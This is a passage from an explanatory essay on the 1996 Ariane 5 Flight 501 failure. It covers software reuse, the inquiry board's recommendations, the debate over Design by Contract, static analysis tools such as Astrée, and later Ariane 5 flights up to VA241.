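Leveson and Weiss describe a less dramatic case in which the profile changed. United Space Alliance, a contractor, adapted aircraft GPS receivers for spacecraft. It expected little extra testing because the receivers had worked well in service, but the work greatly exceeded its planned time and budget. Some design faults had never appeared on aircraft flights lasting minutes or hours and became a concern only on much longer space flights. Manufacturers had also left known errors in place because they did not affect existing customers.

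A software error that was harmless in the Therac-20 radiation-therapy machine killed patients in the later Therac-25.

Reusing code unchanged was the mistake on Ariane 5, but changing reused code can be just as dangerous. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999, used software from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. Developers replaced an equation because the new spacecraft had different thrusters. According to the developers, the old equation included a factor of 4.45 to convert imperial units to metric, but nobody had marked it clearly in the code, and the new equation left it out. Managers had accepted an argument that the software was "just like" the earlier version. On both projects, engineers lacked a clear record of what the old software depended on, so they could not safely judge what to keep or change.

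Leveson and Weiss say reused software should come with four kinds of information: the reasons for its design, the assumptions made about its operating environment, links from each system requirement down to the code, and the original hazard analysis. This information must also be easy to find. On Ariane, the volume of documents obscured the reasoning about the horizontal bias variable, BH.

They go further and suggest that engineers reuse the specification and write new code. They argue that coding is a small part of the work on a control system, and that repeating it takes much less effort than showing that old code is safe in a new setting. To test the idea, Weiss built reusable specifications for SPHERES, a set of small experimental satellites designed to operate inside the International Space Station.

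This approach might have helped Ariane 5. A specification that gave the reason for the 50-second alignment period would have shown an engineer that the new rocket did not need it. But the limit on BH came from the code and would not have appeared in a specification of the unit's outward behaviour. New programmers might have avoided the overflow only by luck, or created another one.

### A declaration of limits

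The Lions report recommends a more direct remedy for that gap, which is to declare the operating restrictions of every mission-critical device. To be useful, the restrictions have to be stated in terms the customer can check. "BH must not exceed 32,767 counts" would mean little to a trajectory planner. The supplier would have to translate it into something like a maximum horizontal velocity during the 50 seconds after flight mode begins. A trajectory specialist could then take just minutes to compare that limit with Ariane 5's planned flight.

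The supplier can declare only the limits that somebody has noticed, but here the engineers already knew which three conversions they had left unprotected. The declaration would have needed an entry for each, giving the largest safe value and the conditions under which it might be exceeded. To write these entries, the engineers would have had to work out how BH behaved in flight.

The board also wanted somebody to use the list. It recommended a software qualification review of each piece of equipment, with every restriction on its use made explicit to the reviewers (R4). It also recommended that the programme find the assumptions its flight software makes about data from the equipment, check them against those restrictions, and verify the range of every internal variable (R5). It recommended including the trajectory in specifications and test requirements (R10), so that reviewers could compare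 the limits with the flight.

### Would current standards have forced a check?

Rules for reused software have become much more detailed since 1996. The table covers four sets of these rules, two for space and two for other industries.

| Standard | Issue | Main rule for software moved to a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS-Q-ST-80C, European space projects | Revision 2, 30 April 2025 | Assess the software against the new project's requirements; if it is critical, analyse whether a change of environment calls for more checks |
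| NPR 7150.2D, NASA projects | 8 March 2022, due to expire on 8 March 2027 | Verify and validate it to the same level as new software, for its intended use |
| DO-178C, civil aircraft | December 2011 | Reassess system safety for the new aircraft |
| IEC 61508, industrial safety systems | Second edition, 2010 | If claiming that it is "proven in use", show that old and new conditions are close enough |

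The European Cooperation for Space Standardization first issued the European standard on 19 April 1996, according to its change log (ECSS, 2024). That was less than seven weeks before Flight 501, too late to affect the inertial unit.

The current ECSS standard (2025) requires suppliers to assess existing software against the project's functional and performance requirements, and to record the results and assumptions in a reuse file. This alone might not have exposed the overflow, because the partners had left the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The rule on critical software might have helped more, because it requires suppliers to analyse the need for further verification and validation after "any change in the environment" in which the software operates. A new rocket is clearly such a change, so the programme would have had to consider further testing, though it could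 still have decided that none was necessary.

The standard also calls for engineers to assess how relevant a product's service history is to its new environment, and that question applies to the 57 launches. But the assessment applies only when records of the original development are missing and engineers cannot fully reconstruct them. A rule that ECSS added in 2017 fits Flight 501 better. If one software component can make a more critical one fail, both must have the higher classification. The alignment function had no use after lift-off, but it could stop the processor that navigation needed, so under this rule it would have had to meet the same standard as navigation.

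NASA's wording is the strongest of the four. It requires project managers to check a reused component as thoroughly as a similar new one "for its intended use", and the intended use of the inertial unit's software on Flight 501 was to guide Ariane 5 along Ariane 5's trajectory. The on-board computer's program had gone through closed-loop simulations of the flight, and equal treatment would probably have put the inertial unit's software through them too. NASA managers can seek relief from a requirement, but they must record the risk and get approval from a technical authority outside the project's chain of command.

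DO-178C might have done the least to prevent the failure. It treats reused code as previously developed software and requires a new safety assessment when a manufacturer installs it in another aircraft. But if the software's criticality level and the certification rules stay the same, its provision for new installations requires no additional work on the software. Guidance software would have been highly critical on both rockets. The safety assessment might have caught the problem, but only if somebody had recognised that the trajectory affected the alignment function.

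IEC 61508 comes closest to the statistical argument. A supplier who calls a component proven in use must show that its earlier conditions of use, including its operational profile, were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and must analyse or test the effect of any differences. Under that requirement, it would have been hard to overlook that horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. However, suppliers can justify existing software in other ways. The standard also recommends statistical testing, although, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, it acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by that method.

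All four sets of rules would have given an engineer grounds to ask about the trajectory, and NASA's would probably have led to a test. But all four depend on people recognising which differences matter. If the Ariane partners believed that the two rockets' flight profiles were not significantly different, as Garlington infers, they could have signed a statement saying so in good faith. The board's recommendation to put trajectory data in the specification and test requirements makes that mistake less likely, because the supplier then has to test the unit using the trajectory it will actually fly.

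## What kind of error was it, and would a written contract have prevented it?

The engineers who argued over Flight 501 mostly accepted the board's account of the overflow, but they disagreed about what kind of mistake caused it. The board blamed the inertial unit's software. Le Lann blamed system engineering, and Jézéquel and Meyer blamed the reuse of software that had no precise specification.

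Jézéquel and Meyer also claimed that a written contract stating the largest horizontal bias (BH) the conversion could accept would "probably" have prevented the crash. This claim is too strong for a contract in the code, because the unit's specification included no Ariane 5 trajectory for reviewers to compare with that limit. A limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity in the specification of the whole unit would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

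### Five professions, five errors

The Lions report attributes the loss to "specification and design errors in the software" of the inertial unit. The board did not sort its findings into these two categories, but most are easy to classify. The specification required any exception to stop the processor, and it lacked the trajectory data. The unprotected conversion was a design error. The board added that the overflow "in itself did not cause the mission to fail", so its verdict covers more than one mistake.

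Within a year, Nuseibeh had heard five readings of the board's report, and each profession found the error in its own field.

| Profession | Kind of error | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Programming: a conversion overflowed and the program handled the exception badly | Better programming practice |
| Designers | Design: the system allowed only for random hardware failures | Not letting a software exception stop working hardware |
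| Requirements engineers | Requirements: alignment ran in flight although Ariane 5 did not need it | Tracing every function to a current requirement |
| Test engineers | Testing: nobody tried the unit on Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory | Ground tests and better reviews |
| Project managers | Management: the review process was inadequate | Closer cooperation, with clear authority |

Nuseibeh considers all five valid and adds poor risk management as a sixth. He also reports a colleague's observation that researchers made these claims, while practitioners were much less keen to accept the blame.

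Most of the table is consistent with the board's findings. The requirements engineers made one factual mistake in thinking that earlier Ariane models had needed alignment after lift-off. But we can't tell from the table which error was the real one, because almost any of the remedies might have saved the rocket.

### Le Lann's case for system engineering

System engineers divide a large problem into parts, specify each part, and show that the parts together solve the whole problem. Software engineers then build the software parts. Le Lann finds ten faults behind Flight 501 and assigns all of them to system engineering. Three concern capturing requirements, five concern design, and two concern dimensioning, his term for choosing quantities such as the size of a memory block or the number of inertial units.

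The size of BH depended on physics, so he thought system engineers, not programmers, should have determined it. They should have worked out its maximum value on the planned flight, chosen a format that could hold it, and included the result in the programmers' specification.

Le Lann supports this with a thought experiment. If engineers had built the conversion into a chip with the same 16 bits instead of writing it in Ada, the rocket would have been lost in the same way, and the inquiry board would presumably have reported a hardware design error. He concludes that the label "software error" is uninformative, because the storage was too small in either case.

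The thought experiment shows that the size of the storage did not depend on the use of software, but not that the unit's design was sound. A chip designer would also have had to decide what should happen when a value did not fit, and stopping the whole unit would have been just as bad a choice in hardware.

He goes further and says that the flight would still have failed if engineers had proved every module correct against its specification. That is true if they had proved only that the software follows its shutdown rule. But to prove that the software never raises an exception, they would have needed an upper bound on BH, which nobody could have supplied without asking how fast the rocket would move sideways.

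Le Lann wrongly states that BH determined the nozzle commands, which overstates BH's importance to the flight. This mistake barely weakens this part of his case, because BH grew with horizontal velocity regardless of how it was used.

He is less fair to the board when he describes its recommendations as almost exclusively about software. The board also asked for trajectory data in specifications and for clearer authority among the partners, which are system-engineering remedies, even if it mentions only software in its one-line verdict.

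### Was there a single root cause?

Le Lann's later note, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, reduces the ten faults to one, the failure to specify that alignment should stop at lift-off. If somebody had specified this, the overflow could not have happened, and he finds no earlier cause behind the omission. The title refers to an imaginary rocket between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, which has Ariane 5's technology but still needs alignment in flight. In his view, the programme had in effect specified its software for that rocket.

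He argues that only an Ariane 5 engineer could have known that alignment was useless after lift-off, because whether it is needed depends on the launcher's technology. Deciding what a new launcher needs is part of system engineering, so the error must have been made there.

This argument depends on his mistaken belief that Ariane 4 needed alignment in flight. An engineer who had never heard of Ariane 5 could have specified that alignment should stop at lift-off, and the unit would then have reached Ariane 5 without the danger.

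Le Lann also calls the necessary knowledge "natural and obvious" to Ariane 5 engineers, but it may not have existed when it was first needed. Ladkin quotes a paper by the board member Colin O'Halloran, who thought it unclear whether engineers at that stage of the programme could have anticipated that Ariane 5 would have no use for a quick restart. Later design decisions may have made the feature redundant. If so, the project's mistake was not revisiting the requirement after the countdown changed, which is close to Nuseibeh's complaint about risk management.

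### The case for a reuse error

Jézéquel and Meyer reach their diagnosis by elimination. They rule out incompetence and bad management because the programme was carefully organised and had systematic procedures. They don't blame Ada, because programmers could have used it to catch the exception. They reject a design error because the analysis of BH was right for Ariane 4, and they reject an implementation error because programmers need not check for something they have proved impossible. They also reject a testing error, since nobody can test everything. They conclude that it was a reuse error, specifically the reuse of a module without a precise specification.

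Two of these steps are weak. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse BH, so there was no proof that the missing check was unnecessary. Although nobody can test everything, a single realistic simulation of a normal flight would have revealed this fault.

The missing proof supports the case for a written contract, because if the engineers had been required to write down a limit on horizontal velocity, they would have discovered that they did not yet have one.

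The software consultant Tom DeMarco agreed with the article in a letter to the magazine that published it. He thought a contract would almost certainly have caught the problem and that almost no other defence was likely to. Garlington points out that the board's report contradicts the second claim, since the board named a test that would have exposed the failure.

### What a contract contains

Design by Contract is a way of writing software in which programmers state the conditions each routine depends on and the results it must produce. A *precondition* must be true when the routine is called, and a *postcondition* must be true when it finishes. An *invariant* must stay true of the data except while a routine is changing it. Eiffel, the programming language Meyer designed, has keywords for all three, and its tools can check them while the program runs or extract them as documentation.

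For example, a square-root routine that works only with real numbers has the precondition that its input is not negative, and the postcondition that the square of its result equals the input to within a small rounding error. The error is in the calling program if it passes −4, and in the routine if the program passes 9 and gets back 5.

Jézéquel and Meyer's example for Ariane is a short Eiffel routine, `convert`. It takes the horizontal bias as an integer, requires it to be no greater than the constant `Maximum_bias`, and returns another integer.

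Garlington found that this precondition would not have caught the fault. The overflow happened while the unit was converting a floating-point number to an integer. A routine that takes an integer would be called only after that conversion, and by then the processor had already raised its exception. The mistake in the precondition comes from the article's incorrect description of the fault as a conversion of a 64-bit integer.

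Garlington also objects that the example sets no lower limit, so it would accept a negative number too large to fit, and that it leaves the value of `Maximum_bias` open. These faults are easy to repair. A corrected version might look like this:

```eiffel
counts (bias, count_size: REAL_64): INTEGER_16
      -- The bias, as a whole number of counts
   require
      valid_count:   count_size > 0
      not_too_large: bias / count_size <= 32767
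      not_too_small: bias / count_size >= -32768
   do
      -- The conversion goes here
   ensure
      accurate: (Result * count_size - bias).abs <= count_size
   end
```

The routine now takes a floating-point number and checks the scaled value against both ends of the 16-bit range. The postcondition requires the stored number to be within one count of the original.

Even a correct precondition may mean little to a reader. Garlington's paper ends with a small Ada program that uses invented figures. The permitted range is −25 to 25 units, and the highest value on Ariane 4 is 20, which the program stores as 26,214, below the maximum of 32,767. If the value were five times as large on Ariane 5, it would reach 100, four times the limit. The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to know both the limit of 25 and the factor of five to do it.

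### Would anyone have acted on it?

Jézéquel and Meyer thought that a contract could have helped during the flight, in testing or in review.

"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" says that contract checks would probably not have helped during the flight, because programmers short of processor time would have switched them off. Leaving them on might not have saved the rocket either, because a broken precondition raises an exception, and the software's rule was to shut down the processor after any exception.

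They thought the checks "might" have caught the error in testing. Garlington replies that the supplier did not have the right data for such a test, and that Ariane 4 data would never have broken the precondition. With Ariane 5 data, the test engineers would have seen the unit shut itself down whether or not the code contained a contract. He adds that engineers who test with the checks on and fly with them off are flying a program they have not tested, because removing the checks changes its timing and compiled code. He had documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with the checks and faulty code without them.

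Jézéquel and Meyer put most of their weight on review. They argued that any quality-assurance team "worth its salt" would have compared every call with the precondition and seen the conflict at once. Garlington treats this as a chain in which every link has to hold:

1. The programmers write the precondition, and write it correctly.
2. The reviewers have the expertise to judge it.
3. They read the code and not some other document.
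4. They pick out this precondition from all the others.
5. They have the information about Ariane 5 that would show a problem.

He gives no probabilities, but each added link makes the chain less likely to hold. If each of the five links independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain has only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For the chain to be more likely than not to hold, each link needs a chance of more than about 87 per cent.

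Some of the links are stronger than Garlington allows. He doubts that the programmers would have written the precondition, because they thought an overflow improbable. But the engineers had already listed the BH conversion as one of seven at risk, so they would probably have written this precondition if their method had called for preconditions. The list also makes it less likely that reviewers would have overlooked it among hundreds of others, since only three of the seven conversions had no protection.

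The last step is the weakest. Without the Ariane 5 trajectory, a reviewer at the supplier could not have checked whether the flight would satisfy even a perfect precondition. The check also required tracing BH back through the alignment calculations to the rocket's motion, which Garlington considers easy to get wrong by hand.

A defender of contracts could reasonably answer that a reviewer who has to confirm that BH stays below a limit, and finds no trajectory to check it against, has a reason to ask for one. Garlington doubts that a busy reviewer would have challenged a decision that all the partners had accepted. Nobody can now settle how the reviewers would have acted, but the article gives too little support for its "probably". Garlington found no controlled study in it and no example of the method being used in a comparable system.

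Garlington (1997), in *Rebuttal to Ariane paper*, responds to Jézéquel, who had denied claiming that contracts were either sufficient or necessary to save the rocket. Jézéquel described the article as a two-page attempt to interest readers in contracts for reused components. He did think it necessary for engineers to check a component's specification before using it in a new setting. He also pointed out that assertions are physically in the code but logically part of the specification, and that tools can extract them for people who don't read code.

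Jézéquel is right that a smoke alarm will probably prevent deaths in a fire, even though it is neither a guarantee nor the only way to prevent them. But Garlington's argument is about the probability of a chain of steps, and Jézéquel's answer does not make the last step any more likely.

### A whole device was reused

The alignment code that calculated BH and the conversion that overflowed both came from the Ariane 4 inertial unit, which the project reused whole on Ariane 5. A check of every call inside the unit would have found Ariane 4 code calling Ariane 4 code. Jézéquel and Meyer wrote that reviewers would have seen Ariane 5's calling software break the conditions of the Ariane 4 routines it called, but there was no Ariane 5 calling software inside the unit. The rocket's motion was new, and it entered through the sensors.

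Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, restated the case and answered this objection. He argued that Eiffel programmers routinely check each call against its contract, that doing so takes little effort, and that here it would not even have needed a test. David Gillon replied that the project had reused a complete piece of equipment as an off-the-shelf part, assuming that its Ariane 4 requirements still held. The people who made that assumption did so years after the original design, and they worked outside the unit's software team, perhaps in another country. He thought Eiffel could have made a difference only if the whole Ariane 5 development had used it.

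Meyer answered that Eiffel programmers often use parts built with other technology. Before using one, they have to ask what its conditions of use are and write them down as a contract. He conceded that their answer may be wrong, but said that asking is the important step.

This is a better argument than the one in the original article, because it puts the contract at the boundary where the new conditions entered. It is also much closer to the board's recommendations, which Meyer dismissed as more management and more testing. One of those recommendations, in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, is to check the code's implicit assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment, which amounts to a contract written in ordinary language.

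Writing a contract for a whole device is harder than writing one for a conversion. Joachim Durchholz, another contributor to the thread, sketched a contract for the inertial unit that requires the rocket's velocity to stay at or below a maximum. His example maximum is 3,600, with no unit given. Flight 501 was travelling at 857 kilometres an hour, or 238 metres per second, when it went out of control, so it would have satisfied this contract in either unit. The relevant limit was on horizontal velocity while alignment was still running, and only somebody who already understood how BH behaved in flight could have specified that limit.

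Ladkin, drawing on O'Halloran's paper, denied in 2005 that there had been any software reuse. When the engineers replaced Ariane 4's mechanical gyros with laser gyros, they wrote new Ada software in place of the old assembler code and carried over only the requirements. This would explain how an obsolete calculation got into the laser-gyro unit, but it covers only the change of gyros. The Ada software was then practically the same on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, according to Lions, and most people would call that reuse.

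### Ladkin's middle position

Ladkin reviewed the dispute in March 1998 and found Jézéquel and Meyer's reasoning fundamentally mistaken. He divides a system into requirements, design and hardware. Everybody agreed the hardware had worked, so the error had to lie in the requirements or the design. Jézéquel and Meyer ruled out a design error, which should have led them to the requirements. Instead they proposed adding notes to individual modules, which is a remedy for design errors.

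He still agreed with their practical advice that engineers should write down the range a conversion assumes and that safety reviewers should read it. He even put part of the blame on the programming language. Ladkin explains in his overview of the dispute that some languages could force programmers to specify what happens after every possible data error. To repeat the Ariane fault in such a language, a programmer would have to write a handler that does nothing, and inspectors could ask to see every such handler.

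On Ariane the inspectors would have found three, so Ladkin's proposal would have made the question of BH harder to miss. They would still have needed information from outside the code to answer it.

By 2005 he agreed with Le Lann that the fault was one of system engineering.

### Facts and the meaning of "cause"

The board's report settles several of the factual disagreements among these. BH was not used to steer the rocket. Alignment had no use after lift-off, even on Ariane 4. The on-board computers kept running after the exception and steered by the failed unit's diagnostic data, although Jézéquel and Meyer wrote that the exception crashed them.

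The public evidence also does not show when Ariane 5's engineers could first have known that they didn't need the quick restart. Nor can anyone show what a reviewer would have done with a written precondition. Stanley Allen, a contributor to Meyer's thread, thought that supporters of any technique could honestly claim only that it might have made the failure less likely. The evidence on contracts supports only that claim.

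The rest of the dispute is about the meaning of "cause". Under one common test, a condition is a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. Flight 501 has many causes by that test.

| Suppose that … | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Alignment had stopped at lift-off | No overflow |
| The software had capped BH at its limit | No exception from BH |
| An exception had stopped only the alignment task | Both units keep navigating |
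| Horizontal velocity had built up as slowly as on Ariane 4 | No overflow |
| Engineers had run the unit's software on the planned trajectory | They see the shutdown before launch |

Le Lann means something narrower, the root cause that no other cause precedes, and he thinks there is exactly one. Ladkin finds the argument "compelling" and supports it with a causal graph that Karsten Loer drew from the board's report. But below the exception, the graph has separate branches for the alignment function that nobody had disabled, the high value of BH on the new trajectory, and the missing protection. None of these conditions produced the others, so the graph gives no reason to choose only one as the root.

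Meyer instead asks which preventive measures a careful team would have taken as part of its normal routine. He accepts that many measures would have prevented the accident, but says anyone can name one after the event. His question is about the best remedy, so his answer can differ from an account of the earliest cause without contradicting it.

Le Lann and Meyer label the error differently, but their practical advice is similar. Both want somebody to find out, before a reused unit flies, what conditions it will meet. Le Lann concedes that a good software method might, "with luck", have led a programmer to ask about the range of horizontal velocity. He thinks that system engineers should supply the range without being asked, whereas Meyer wants a contract that makes somebody ask.

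## What was changed afterwards, and did it work?

The inquiry board made 14 recommendations, covering almost every weakness that engineers later argued about. Ariane 5 flew another 116 times before it retired in July 2023, and the overflow never destroyed another rocket. But in January 2018 an Ariane 5 took off with a value in both of its inertial units that was right for most missions but not for this one, and the standard checks missed the error.

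### The recommendations

The table groups the recommendations, as ESA published them, by the weakness that each addresses.

| Weakness | Recommendations | What the board wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Functions not needed in flight | R1 | Switch off alignment at lift-off, and run nothing in flight without a need for it |
| Incomplete testing | R2, R11 | Closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible, complete simulations before every mission, and a fresh look at how well old tests covered existing equipment |
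| Hidden assumptions | R5, R10, R12 | Find the assumptions in all flight software, put the trajectory in specifications, and keep code and its justifications consistent |
| Response to failures | R3, R6, R7, R8 | Keep sensors sending data, confine exceptions to one task, send more failure data to the ground, and count software faults when deciding which components are critical |
| Weak reviews | R4, R9, R13 | Review the software in each piece of equipment, bring in outsiders, and set up a team to write strict rules for qualifying software |
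| Divided responsibility | R14 | Clear authority and simple interfaces between the partners |

Besides preventing the overflow, R1 is useful against faults that nobody has found, because a function that isn't running can't raise an exception.

R5 covered much more than the inertial unit. Engineers were to propose solutions to potential problems in the on-board computer's software, especially in the switch from one computer to the other, and outside experts were to review those solutions.

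Some recommendations are much easier to verify than others. Anyone with the code can check whether alignment stops at lift-off. It would be hard to prove whether the partners complied with R14, which requires only that a more transparent organisation "must be considered".

### Cost and delay

In July 1996 Furniss reported that the new measures could cost up to $320 million, in a programme already 20 per cent over budget, and would delay the next flight until well into 1997. ESA's estimate had reached 313 million ECU by December. Both figures were forecasts made before the second test flight.

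Aviation Week had expected the second Ariane 5 to fly in mid-April 1997, but it launched on 30 October, nearly 17 months after the first.

At least one of the board's testing recommendations matches later practice. In R2, the board recommended complete simulations before any mission, and by 2018 the programme was running a test on its functional simulator before each launch. In the other well-documented change, engineers began checking the flight software with static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

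### Checking every possible value

A test shows what a program does with the inputs chosen for it, while static analysis can cover all the inputs in a given range at once. The simplest version is interval analysis, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity through every operation.

Here is an invented program, loosely modelled on the horizontal bias (BH) conversion:

```ada
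Bias   := 2.0 * Velocity + Drift;
Counts := Bias / 0.01;
Output := Integer_16 (Counts);
```

Suppose the velocity lies between 0 and 40, and the drift between −5 and 5. Doubling the velocity gives a range from 0 to 80. Adding the drift widens it to −5 to 85, and dividing by 0.01 gives −500 to 8,500. Both ends are well within the 16-bit limits, so the conversion cannot overflow for any inputs in these ranges.

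The result depends on the range that the user supplies for the velocity.

| Velocity supplied | Range of `Bias` | Range of `Counts` | Fits in 16 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | −5 to 85 | −500 to 8,500 | Yes |
| 0 to 200, five times as fast | −5 to 405 | −500 to 40,500 | No |
| Unknown, so −1,000 to 1,000, the most the sensor can report | −2,005 to 2,005 | −200,500 to 200,500 | No |

The code is identical in all three rows. An analysis that used Ariane 4's velocities would have passed the BH conversion, but that would not have shown the conversion was safe on Ariane 5. The unit's specification omitted the trajectory, so anyone working from it would have lacked the velocity needed to check the conversion for Ariane 5.

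The third row covers inputs whose range nobody knows. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, suggests assuming that such an input can take any value its hardware register can hold. On that assumption, an analyser run in the 1980s or 1990s would very probably have raised an alarm about BH. The engineers had already listed BH among seven variables at risk, but the alarm would also have required them to give a figure for the range.

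The same arithmetic can be worked backwards to find a velocity limit. For `Counts` to stay at or below 32,767, `Bias` must be at most 327.67, which limits the velocity to about 161 with the worst drift. An analyser can therefore help a supplier work out the operating limits that the board wanted declared.

### Loops and false alarms

Flight software repeats its calculations in a loop every few milliseconds, and loops make interval analysis harder. *Interprétation Abstraite* (Cousot, 2000) gives a small example in which a variable starts at 1 and the program adds 1 to it while it is below 10,000. If the analyser follows the loop round by round, the range it computes for the variable is 1 to 1, then 1 to 2, then 1 to 3, and takes about 10,000 rounds to settle.

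The usual shortcut is called widening. When the upper end of the variable's range keeps growing, the analyser treats it as unlimited, then applies the loop's condition, which limits the range inside the loop to between 1 and 9,999. When the loop ends, the variable must be exactly 10,000, which fits in 16 bits.

When a loop has no such condition, the upper limit of a quantity that builds up, such as a rocket's horizontal velocity, depends on how long the loop runs, so somebody has to specify that too. For the alignment function, somebody would have had to write down that about 40 of its 50 seconds came after lift-off.

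Intervals also lose information. Suppose *x* and *y* are always equal and lie between 0 and 10. Then *x* + 1 − *y* is always 1, and dividing by it is safe. An analyser that tracks only the two separate ranges computes a range of −9 to 11, which includes zero, so it warns of a division by zero that can't happen. Cousot uses this expression to show that a method that also tracks how *x* and *y* are related can remove the false alarm.

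Monniaux explains in *Analyse statique*, a French thesis on static analysis, that no method can be fully automatic, never wrong, and able to prove every true property of every program, unless it is restricted to programs with limited memory or running time. Tools that have to be safe give up on proving every true property, so they raise alarms they can't resolve. If an analyser raises alarms on 3 per cent of the lines in a 200,000-line program, somebody has to investigate 6,000 lines.

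### From Ariane 5 to Airbus

INRIA built an analyser called IABC around 1993 to look for errors such as overflows and divisions by zero. Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues report in *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation* that developers then scaled it up for Ariane 5's Ada programs, and that PolySpace Technologies turned it into a commercial product. Monniaux traces that product to Alain Deutsch's work at INRIA on Ariane 5's code.

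PolySpace handled floating-point arithmetic poorly. Astrium, which by then built Ariane 5, had to turn off the check for floating-point overflow to limit false alarms. The company had also planned to use this kind of analysis on the safety software of the ATV, a cargo ship for the International Space Station, but gave up because it produced too many false alarms.

A second analyser, Astrée, did better by specialising in control software written in C. Souyris and Delmas's *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* describes its use at Airbus on a program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours on a PC. The first run produced 467 alarms, and adjusting how the tool handled loops reduced the number to 327.

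One of the published alarms concerns the same kind of fault as the one on Flight 501. The program converts a floating-point number to a 32-bit integer, and Astrée calculated that the number might reach almost 7 billion, more than three times the limit. The alarm doesn't prove that the number ever gets that large, so an engineer has to work backwards through the program to find out whether the value is real or a product of the tool's approximations. Every alarm must be checked this way, because Astrée treats the program as stopping at a possible error, so one alarm can hide others further on.

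Bouissou and colleagues report that Astrée eventually raised no false alarms on the flight control software of the Airbus A340 and A380. They also tried it on a version of the ATV's safety software, where it analysed 8,000 lines of control code in two and a half minutes and 6,000 lines of navigation code in under two. It found several bugs, including a faulty numerical protection. After the team added some protections and supplied some facts for the analysis to rely on, no false alarms remained.

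The trial was less realistic than those figures suggest. The ATV's flight software was written in Ada, which Astrée could not read, so the team ran it on a C version that Astrium had not developed to its usual standard.

In the study, Astrée could often prove that a calculation needed no protection, which let engineers save processor time by leaving out unnecessary checks. The Ariane 4 engineers had relied on judgement to decide which checks to leave out, under pressure to meet the 80 per cent workload target. With an analyser and a real upper limit on horizontal velocity, they could have saved the processor time and known that it was safe.

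Such tools are now ordinary commercial products. MathWorks, which bought PolySpace, lists versions for C, C++ and Ada on its *Polyspace Products* page. According to *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability*, a MathWorks customer story and therefore advertising, the launcher company EADS used the tool on 100,000 lines of Ada, some of it from subcontractors. Later versions of Astrée can analyze programs whose tasks run concurrently.

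### Would an analyser have prevented the accident?

Monniaux says that Gilles Kahn, the INRIA computer scientist on the inquiry board, wanted its report to blame a "research deficit", but the wording was refused. Monniaux thinks engineers might have avoided the accident if good automatic analysers had been available.

That is possible, but the basic idea was not new. Cousot dates interval analysis to 1975, and the BH conversion line, a copy of which Miné (2012) shows to students in *Introduction*, is about as simple a target as an analyser could have. However, no tool in the 1980s could analyse a whole flight program.

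Even a perfect tool would still have needed the trajectory as input. Monniaux also asks what an analysis is worth if people end up using the system outside the conditions the analysis assumed. Similarly, Souyris and Delmas say that Astrée's results hold only if what the user specifies about the program's environment is true.

A tool also could not have detected that alignment served no purpose during Ariane 5's flight, because that required knowledge of the rocket. The Daedalus project's *Automatic Detection of Runtime Errors* lists "unreachable code" and "uncalled procedure" among the faults that PolySpace looked for. The alignment function was neither, since the program reached it and called it as the requirements specified.

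### The later flights

The second test flight, 502, got past the point where 501 had failed. Its core stage then rolled more than expected and the main engine shut down early, leaving the payload in too low an orbit. Flight 503 succeeded on 21 October 1998, and commercial service began the following year.

Ariane 5 made 117 flights in all, of which 112 succeeded completely.

| Date | Flight | What went wrong | Result |
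|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 1996 | 501 | Both inertial units shut down | Rocket lost |
| 30 October 1997 | 502 | Too much roll, early engine shutdown | Orbit too low |
| 12 July 2001 | 142 | Upper stage gave too little thrust | Orbit too low |
| 11 December 2002 | 157 | Main engine nozzle failed | Rocket lost |
| 25 January 2018 | VA241 | Wrong value in both inertial units | Orbit tilted |

The 2002 loss was the first flight of the more powerful Ariane 5 ECA, which had a new main engine, the Vulcain 2. Times Higher Education's *Arianespace Flight 157* (2003), a reprint of the company's press release, reports that cooling tubes in the wall of the engine's nozzle cracked and leaked. The nozzle overheated and lost its shape, the thrust became lopsided, and the rocket went out of control.

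The 2002 failure was mechanical and had nothing to do with software. But the inquiry said a second factor was that engineers had not fully defined the loads on the engine in flight, which it noted would be hard to reproduce on the ground. In 1996, by contrast, the programme had known the flight conditions but left them out of a test.

Both total losses came on the first flight of a new version. Ariane 5 had six main versions, so two of six first flights were lost, compared with none of the other 111 flights. Six is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the view that a record of success applies only to the configuration that flew.

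### How much credit do the reforms deserve?

Flight 502 was enough to show that the overflow repair worked, because the old software would have failed on any normal Ariane 5 flight.

The absence of another overflow, however, is almost no evidence of whether the other reforms worked, because stopping alignment at lift-off would have been enough to prevent one even if the programme had ignored the other 13 recommendations.

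The wider record is harder to interpret. No later flight failed because of a fault in the flight software. By the formula used earlier for Ariane 4, 116 flights without such a failure mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 2.5 per cent, which is respectable for a launcher. But only one flight came before the reforms, which is too few for a useful comparison, and the programme might have done as well with half the reforms. A count of the faults that the new tests and reviews caught on the ground would be much better evidence of whether they worked.

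### Flight VA241

VA241 was a failure of the kind that better reviews and simulations should prevent. It ended a run of 82 successful flights.

The rocket carried two communications satellites, SES-14 and Al Yah 3. Contact ceased 9 minutes and 26 seconds into the flight because the rocket was not where the tracking station expected it. Both satellites were found working, but in an orbit tilted 20 degrees to the equator instead of 3.

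The cause was again the alignment of the inertial units. Before launch, engineers give the units an azimuth, the compass direction used to align their frame of reference. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) explains that this mission needed an azimuth of 70 degrees, but the units received 90, the usual value for flights to geostationary transfer orbit, which most communications satellites use to reach their final position. As a result, the rocket flew 20 degrees too far south from the first seconds.

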